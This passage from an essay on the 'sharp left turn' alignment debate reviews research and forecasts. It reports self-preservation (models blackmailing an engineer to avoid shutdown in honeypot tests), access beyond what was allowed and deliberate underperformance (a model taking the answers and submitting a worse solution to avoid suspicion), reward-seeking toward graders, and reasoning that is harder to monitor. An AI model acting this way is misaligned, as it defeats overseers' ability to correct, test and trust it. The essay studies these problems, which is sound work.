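Smooth progress can still be very fast, as DeepMind acknowledged in its safety plan. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' efficiency at research was doubling every three months. If that continued, the models would become 16 times as efficient in a year without a jump.

Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in 2021, and by late 2026 he expected very fast progress. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) told an audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the odds of a takeover at something like a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He expected progress to speed up within a year or two as AI began to automate AI research. In an interview quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With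 Paul Christiano*, he said there was a reasonable chance that AI would be much better than humans at almost everything within a year.

Christiano still does not agree with Soares about how the change will happen. In his account, AI speeds up research and the research produces better AI, so progress can be explosive without any single training run making a leap. Mowshowitz remarked that, apart from its timing, this picture is very close to the one Christiano might have given in 2016.

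Many others shortened their forecasts after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 on how much AI was speeding up AI research. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz saw a real chance of full recursive self-improvement and superintelligence within a year. But he also thought people had overreacted, and advised readers to be prepared for things to still look mostly normal in 2029.

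A simple calculation shows why past trends cannot settle the question. Suppose that, by some measure, AI capability doubles every 12 months, so that three doublings take 36 months. Now suppose instead that each doubling takes only 80 percent as long as the one before, because better AI makes research faster. The time needed for n doublings, in months, is then

12(1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8ⁿ⁻¹) = 60(1 − 0.8ⁿ)

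Three doublings now take about 29 months, and noisy data could easily hide the difference. But the total never reaches 60 months, no matter how many doublings occur. In reality, something such as a chip shortage would slow the growth before then. Until it did, capability would rise continuously and still seem to explode in the fifth year.

Christiano and Shah can point out that progress has been continuous, as they expected. Soares can answer that he also expected AIs to keep improving in the ordinary way until the turn. Smooth progress counts against the idea that one model might leap far ahead of the rest without a matching increase in computing power or research, but it is much weaker evidence that people will have enough time to respond.

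### Values that carried over to new situations

Researchers can test on a small scale whether trained values persist in new situations. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied honeypots, fictional scenarios in which a model can achieve a strong goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three honeypots, which tested for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

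| Extra training data | Amount | Average rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also gives ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

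The advice data differed most from the test. It consisted of ordinary chats in which the user had the dilemma, while in the test the model itself had to act, using software tools. The advice data still worked as well as 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test, and the model trained on it also did better on a broader audit of its behavior.

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate of misbehavior was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training.

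In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced its rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Many described ordinary but difficult conversations, and the narrator explained what the AI was thinking.

These results are good evidence for the optimists. Millidge argued that a model's understanding of human values could guide it in situations its training did not cover, and here a small amount of training seems to have made a model act on that understanding. The results also fit Pope's view that values come mostly from data, which developers can choose.

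But the new situations were missing only from the extra training. The model had already read a great deal of human opinion about blackmail. Soares's claim is about an AI that discovers options nobody has written about, which Kutasov and colleagues didn't test. They also had no systematic evidence of how well their methods work as models become more capable.

Some of their other results show that a model can behave well in one setting and badly in another. Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage cancer research in a scenario if the AI there had a name other than Claude. The researchers think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. Its restraint therefore depended partly on whether it saw itself as Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail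 in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

### Whether the effects last

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether such improvements survive reinforcement learning. They applied it to four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had already trained on documents about the constitution. Those three kept their advantage over the fourth, and reinforcement learning continued to improve their behavior.

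The reinforcement learning in this experiment was meant to make the model harmless, so it had much the same aim as the documents. OpenAI's experiment with alignment documents was closer to the case the pessimists worry about. In that experiment, the documents' effects on similar tests tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so their results don't contradict each other. Neither experiment shows that good values survive long training that mainly rewards success.

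Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that identical training in good behavior can lead to different values. They trained models on documents about different specifications, which are descriptions of how a model should behave, and then trained them all on the same examples. How the models generalized from those examples depended on which specification the documents were about.

This supports part of Soares's argument because it shows that training examples can leave a model's values undetermined. Developers who looked only at the examples could not have predicted which values the model would adopt. But developers can influence those values by choosing the documents. Whether this is reassuring depends on how well the chosen values persist when a model becomes much more capable, which is the original disagreement.

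Lindsey (2026), from another group at Anthropic, was more pessimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This assessment and Kutasov and colleagues' findings can both be true, although they seem to conflict. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, most of the simpler methods worked badly and a few careful ones worked well. Lindsey's statement is a general judgment about many attempts and gives no success rate.

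The optimists can conclude that good methods exist and developers are learning to find them. The pessimists can answer that developers still find them by trial and error, and that the sharp left turn may not allow another trial. The evidence fits both readings because, in all of these experiments, developers could measure the results and retrain the models.

### Models that learn to please the grader

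Training can also give a model an aim its developers did not want. A grader, such as a program that checks answers, scores the model's work. As in the telephone company example, good scores do not show whether the model aims for the scores themselves or for what its developers intend.

To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders. They used versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders value honesty. The other learned the reverse.

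The researchers left these claims out of the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize a test. In earlier examples, models had guessed that they were being tested and sided with the users because they thought the graders would reward that.

The copies then faced a coding task in which they could either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work. The gap between the copies measures how strongly the grader influences the model:

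D = P(break promise | grader rewards finishing) − P(break promise | grader rewards honesty)

A model that ignored both parties would have a gap near zero. One that followed OpenAI's leaders would have a negative gap, because the leaders and the grader always wanted opposite things. The gap was 16 percentage points (40 − 24) for a version from early in the run and 78 points (87 − 9) for a late version.

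The researchers found a similar trend on 14 coding tests, where most conflicts were about harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers. Its behavior changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which suggests that it had not simply become more willing to believe the documents. However, the strength of the trend varied from test to test, and all the versions of the model came from a single training run.

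Soares could cite this as a small example of what he feared. Trying to please the grader works in many tasks, so varied training keeps rewarding it. Developers cannot easily train it away, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants gets full marks. Højmark and colleagues expect such a model to generalize badly when no grader is present or when a grader can no longer affect it. The second case would include an AI that had become too powerful for people to control.

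Byrnes had noticed a similar tendency in human history. He wrote that people have invented things that satisfy their innate drives more and more directly, from ice cream to video games and fentanyl. He argued that a culture can drift in this direction as it gains new options, even if most individuals resist. He did not think everyone wants to maximize their own reward, and said that he, for example, has no wish to take cocaine. The o3 experiment, by contrast, shows a change that training caused in a model's existing behavior. It cannot show whether an AI would drift in a similar way while learning by itself.

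The optimists' reading is also reasonable. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so they don't show how a finished product would behave. The late version broke its promise only 9 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, which suggests that good grading can still produce good conduct. The result also fits Shah's expectation that AIs will learn to pursue rewards within their training tasks rather than long-term plans for taking over the world. Wanting a high score is a flaw, but it doesn't by itself lead a model to plan a takeover.

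### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in others, which researchers call "emergent misalignment." Højmark and colleagues cite experiments in which models that learned to cheat for rewards also became more misaligned on prompts unlike those in their training. One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the unwanted behavior is acceptable in that setting. The model can then get the reward without defying its developers, but the training can still have unwanted effects elsewhere.

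Højmark and colleagues found a related effect in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They compared the ordinary model with one that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Changing what the model believed about its grader shifted its behavior in the grader's favor by an average of 33 percentage points for the ordinary model and 86 points for the one trained to cheat. Training in a specific form of cheating had apparently made the model much more sensitive to graders in general.

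A pessimist can see this as evidence that a model's values are fragile, since a narrow change to its training can have wide and unintended effects. An optimist can see the advice experiment as the same effect working in people's favor, because a small amount of good advice also had wide effects. In both cases the model seems to have learned something more general than the examples it was given. It is therefore implausible that alignment training never generalizes, but developers can't safely assume the direction in which it will generalize, and they often discover it only by testing the model afterward.

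### How much weaker systems can teach

All of this research supports Christiano's 2022 claim that people could learn a lot about alignment before the first critical try. Developers found blackmail in fictional tests, looked for its cause, and developed training that reduced it. They also measured reward-seeking in models too weak to take over. Some of the DeepMind respondents had expected that people could study even problems that would arise naturally only in more capable systems, because researchers can create smaller versions on purpose.

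Real incidents have also provided warnings. Christiano thinks the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. According to the summary that introduces his lectures, the main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and didn't aim to seize full control. If incidents like this one precede more dangerous failures, people will have chances to learn from them.

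The pessimists can reply that finding a problem in a weak system is different from knowing that a solution will work in a strong one. The same summary says that models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly. *Returning to ARC* argues more broadly that many methods for monitoring AIs, or for avoiding training them to seek power, would fail at about the same time if people became unable to recognize malicious behavior even when someone pointed it out to them. This could happen before AI is broadly superhuman.

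Models may also be getting harder to test. Højmark and colleagues describe a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to a task's correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The researchers know this because the model wrote its reasoning down. Lindsey reports that the later Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, developers will depend more on tools that inspect a model's internal activity.

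Byrnes supported testing an AI before its release but did not think the tests could justify high confidence in an AI that keeps learning. He compared this to predicting what humanity will be like in the future, which he was radically uncertain about even though he had seen a lot of human behavior and could examine his own mind.

One DeepMind respondent had questioned why developers should rely on alignment generalizing from safe situations to dangerous ones, when they could also train the AI to do what they want in the dangerous ones. This might work with small, steady steps and good supervision, because each stage would provide new training data. It would not work for an action that gives an AI irreversible control, since people could not correct it afterward.

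In Christiano's lectures, the same evidence can support both confidence in experiments and alarm about their results. He concluded from the failures researchers had studied by 2026 that the available fixes were promising but partial, and that developers might have to slow down or stop.

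## How the form of the exchanges shaped what they settled

Five cruxes were still open after more than three years of argument, and the way people argued may be part of the reason. They used six formats, and the table compares what each produced.

| Format | Statement of the disagreement that both sides accepted | Testable prediction | Change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs (2021) | None, though Ngo and Yudkowsky both answered the two cruxes Soares proposed | Some about the pace of AI progress | Ngo moved about 15 percent of the way towards Yudkowsky, mostly because of arguments about politics |
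| Position posts with comments (Soares, 2022) | None | A turn with no date or threshold | Commenters corrected misreadings, but the main positions stayed the same |
| Anonymous poll (DeepMind, 2022) | A list of cruxes from one team | Expectations without dates | Unknown, because the team ran the poll only once |
| Jointly approved summary (Karnofsky and Soares, 2023) | Yes | A proposed test, though Soares doubted it would give a clear signal | Karnofsky took a new problem seriously but was unsure his estimate had moved |
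| Prize essay and replies (Pope, 2023) | None, though the replies narrowed some claims | No listed alignment technique would clash badly with any listed advance | Mowshowitz withdrew some objections, and the prize judges moved little |
| Review by one author (Byrnes, 2025) | Byrnes's own account of both sides | A transition to autonomous learning that had not yet begun | Byrnes revised his account of the optimists after reading comments |

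This comparison can only suggest causes, because nobody had the same people argue the same point in two formats, and the exchanges also differed in participants, topics and dates.

### What the raw logs left undone

MIRI kept the 2021 logs "deliberately highly unedited and raw" so readers could see the debate roughly as it happened. When the last log came out, five of the main participants agreed to answer questions on LessWrong, as MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced. In MIRI's question thread, a reader pointed out that the series ran to 198,846 words and asked whether anyone would invest in summarizing it. Bensinger did not plan to go beyond the short notes on MIRI's website, but he hoped readers would write detailed partial summaries that included their own views.

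Bensinger listed questions on which people in the field seemed to disagree a lot. The blog post *What is AI alignment about?* (2022) reproduces his list, which has sixteen entries under five headings. Nine are about the path to AGI, such as whether it will come from scaling up systems like GPT-3 and whether people should expect warning shots. Another is whether alignment is hard in the way that writing a secure operating system that has to work on the first try is hard, or more like the engineering side of the Manhattan Project.

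The list includes the question of how continuous progress will be but omits whether alignment will survive a large gain in capabilities, even though Shah and Yudkowsky had argued about that in the final log. It also leaves out who holds which view and what would change their minds, so a reader could use it to find topics but not to follow the dispute.

Another reader asked what the conversations had been for, since nearly everyone involved already thought the danger serious enough to act on. Shah answered that he had wanted to acquire new models of how AI works, and that changing his estimate of the danger had not been a goal. He said that coming to believe a new model would probably be worth more than all his other work in a year, and that if Yudkowsky's model was right, his current research was useless. Shah hadn't really expected to be convinced, and he couldn't easily name anything he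 had changed his mind about, but he was confident that he could now state Yudkowsky's position much better.

### Different ways of talking about the future

Much of the thread was about why the two sides had talked past each other. One participant thought Yudkowsky spoke from a "mainline", a detailed story of how he expected things to go, while his opponents offered statements that were merely not absurd. Christiano replied that he did have a complete picture, but that it was a broad spread of possible futures from which he drew samples. He attributed the contrast to moderate differences in how they thought and larger ones in how they communicated, including the standards they thought a discussion should meet. Shah didn't see why anyone would want to argue from a single mainline.

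Yudkowsky had given his reason in the final log. He thought that any consistent story about how AI works gives a less hopeful forecast than freely combining attractive features does. Two features can each be 50 percent likely and still never occur together. A participant in the thread compared this to someone who claims to be able to imagine a number that is both odd and even because 14 is even and 7 is odd. The participant wanted the optimists to describe at least one hopeful future in full detail. Shah had told Yudkowsky that he did not understand why the principle should hold for every consistent story.

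The same participants were also unsure whether they were answering each other. One commenter thought Yudkowsky often matched a statement to a familiar pattern and then answered the thinking he associated with that pattern, which was only sometimes the speaker's. Shah rejected the suggestion that other researchers relied on Yudkowsky to find the holes in their proposals. He said he tried to break his own proposals, disagreed with Yudkowsky's diagnoses, and usually didn't ask for them because he didn't expect them to help.

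Ngo concluded that further debate would probably run into the same differences over how far to trust abstractions. He thought it would be more productive for people to inhabit Yudkowsky's worldview until they could derive his conclusions themselves, and then look for clearer ways to explain them.

Direct questions sometimes settled more than the long conversations had. Someone asked what happens when alignment methods that worked on weaker systems fail on stronger ones. Christiano answered that such methods usually work while the system cannot outsmart or overpower its overseers, and break down once it can. He was skeptical that the AI would keep some recognizable part of human values. Shah basically agreed, though he said he had barely thought about it. Three months before Soares named the sharp left turn, then, two of his later critics already accepted something close to his account of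 how alignment would fail, though they doubted that it was likely to happen.

Shah also cleared up part of the argument about pivotal acts. He hoped for a cheap alignment method that everyone would use, with regulation to compel anyone who didn't adopt it voluntarily. He expected Yudkowsky to count this as a pivotal act and to deny that such a method would arrive in time. Their disagreement was therefore about whether the method was possible, which they could discuss without the term "pivotal act".

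### A summary that both men approved

Karnofsky and Soares revised *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* until both were reasonably happy with it. In a footnote, Karnofsky wrote that they had probably spent more time on the summary than on the exchange itself, which he thought made sense because trying to express something briefly exposes misunderstandings. Soares's comments appear next to the sections about his views. He wrote that he broadly endorsed two of these sections, though he would have worded them somewhat differently.

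This procedure would probably catch the error that the commenter had noticed in Yudkowsky's replies, because each person can reject an account of their position that they don't recognize. It may also explain why the summary defines a dangerous AI before presenting the arguments about one. But the two men had also chosen to discuss a single imagined training run, a much narrower subject than that of the MIRI conversations, and that alone could have made it easier to agree on a text.

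Readers can see exactly where Soares and Karnofsky disagreed, but they still have little basis for deciding who was right. The extra work gave them no more reason to share Soares's confidence, which he traced to a game he had played in his head. He added that he suspected this was "a frustrating answer".

The DeepMind poll took much less work for each person and recorded eight opinions instead of two. Anonymity may also have made it easier to disagree with colleagues. But nobody could ask an anonymous respondent what an answer meant, which mattered because the poll used one scale for both agreement and importance. The team's list of cruxes was useful, but Yudkowsky had no part in writing it.

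### A term without an agreed meaning

After reading some of the MIRI conversations, one person in the question thread felt less sure what "corrigibility" meant. The term "sharp left turn" caused similar confusion. Later in 2022, someone asked on the forum what it meant, and Christiano found the discussion of it too vague to be helpful.

A later reviewer on LessWrong considered Soares's post one of the most important of 2022 but thought it had failed to get its ideas across to its intended readers. The reviewer thought this might be because the problem is hard to explain to people without an intuition for optimization, because Soares put too little effort into the explanation or deliberately avoided saying something related, or because the post was badly written for a general reader.

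Comments can expose this kind of confusion, but they don't oblige an author to fix it. Writers who wanted to continue the argument had to choose a meaning. The DeepMind team divided the term into three claims, Pope took it to require both a fast takeoff and a failure of alignment, and Byrnes used it for the start of autonomous learning. Some of the later disagreement was therefore between people discussing different events. A co-author who disagreed with Soares would probably have made him settle the meaning first.

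Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a similar complaint about the AI safety community's writing as a whole. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they said they wanted to engage with their critics but found "no standard argument to respond to". The public exchanges partly support this complaint, since neither Yudkowsky's side of the logs nor Soares's post was meant as a full case. But a single text could not represent people who disagree with one another about why AI is dangerous.

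Pope's essay gave opponents a definite argument to answer, and the exchanges that followed cleared up several misreadings, including some by Mowshowitz. Pope also had to tell a reader on the EA Forum that the whole point of the essay was to consider rapid gains from sources other than gradient descent. Little of this reached the next stage of the debate. In a footnote to *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes explained that he was leaving out both of the main replies to Pope because Kulveit's had only confused him and Mowshowitz's seemed to answer very specific points without adding many new arguments.

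### Coming back to old posts

Byrnes wrote his post for LessWrong's annual review, in which users reassess posts from an earlier year and vote on them. The review also prompted shorter reassessments of earlier posts in the debate. In *2023 Longform Reviews*, Arnold describes a category, which includes Byrnes's post, for longer posts that look back at essays "in a more holistic way".

Unlike a quick reply, this format let Byrnes compare several essays, choose the arguments that still mattered, and get criticism of his drafts from two other people. A LessWrong moderator who featured the post wrote that it both described and advanced the "state of the argument". One reader thought the post and a series of fictional dialogues were the furthest anyone had got in public towards understanding the disagreement over how hard alignment is. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, a post from September 2025,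 drew on Byrnes's post for a way to combine Pope's view with the opposing one.

None of the people Byrnes discussed had approved his account of them. He also had trouble making his own use of the term clear. He explained it repeatedly to the reader who had raised gradual scaling, and thanked the reader for being his "guinea pig". The reader eventually said that the two didn't seem to disagree much. The reader's first comment had responded to arguments about scaling made elsewhere, not to anything in the post.

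### A more structured attempt

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether careful organization could bring people's views closer together. It ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

Twenty-two people took part in the project over eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven were skeptics, of whom nine were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events, and two were domain experts. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who were concerned about AI. The skeptics prepared by reading a series of Karnofsky's blog posts. Participants discussed their forecasts online and met a member of the other group on a video call every two weeks, where each had to summarize the other's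 view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

All of them forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end |
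|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, but the discussions do not account for all of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the response of policymakers and the public to AI after the release of GPT-4. In a survey at the end, the two groups could summarize each other's best arguments well.

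The participants and researchers also proposed about 250 possible cruxes that events could settle, usually by 2030. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would on average reduce the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. If U is a catastrophe and C is a possible discovery, a consistent forecaster's present estimate is an average of the estimates they would hold after learning the answer:

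P(U) = P(C) P(U | C) + P(not C) P(U | not C)

Suppose a skeptic puts P(U) at 0.1 percent. If a discovery would raise that to 1 percent, the skeptic can give the discovery at most a 10 percent chance, because 10 percent of 1 percent is already the full 0.1 percent. A better discussion can change the skeptic's beliefs, but it can't produce a crux that the skeptic expects to matter a great deal.

### Whether the question was the obstacle

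This study is the best evidence that the format was not the main problem. The organizers provided a precise question, moderators, plenty of time and a check that each side understood the other, yet the two groups still ended far apart. Experts and superforecasters had not persuaded each other much in an earlier 2022 tournament either, though opponents had less contact there.

The comparison with the sharp left turn is imperfect because the participants were forecasting all existential risk from AI rather than judging one account of how alignment fails, and because many of the people who argued with Yudkowsky already took the danger seriously. There was also no control group. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that people may be able to summarize an argument without understanding it deeply, and that deeper understanding may take longer to reach.

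But much the same dispute arose in the study and in the MIRI conversations. In the study, the concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting and wanted real demonstrations of dangerous AI. Ngo diagnosed his dispute with Yudkowsky in a similar way. The two formats were very different, which makes it less likely that either one caused the dispute.

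In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, one reader suggested that the concerned group relied on theory because it was predicting a break with history, while the skeptics could point to the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade good forecasters strongly suggests an argument is weak. The sharp left turn is particularly vulnerable to this objection. Soares thought most of the early evidence was already available, so his opponents could not expect many more demonstrations before the turn.

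Opponents tend to do better when they can gather evidence together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked with their critics. About 34 percent said someone's beliefs had changed, 24 percent said nobody's had, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but one said the joint studies had shown when each side's intuition held. No pair of opponents in the sharp left turn debate ran an experiment together.

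The format probably most affected how clearly people could state their disagreements. Karnofsky and Soares did this best, yet even they barely changed their views, which suggests that the lack of decisive evidence was a larger obstacle to agreement than the format. Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter-term forecasts will resolve in 2030, but the institute leaves open how far people should then trust the more accurate group on the risk by 2100.
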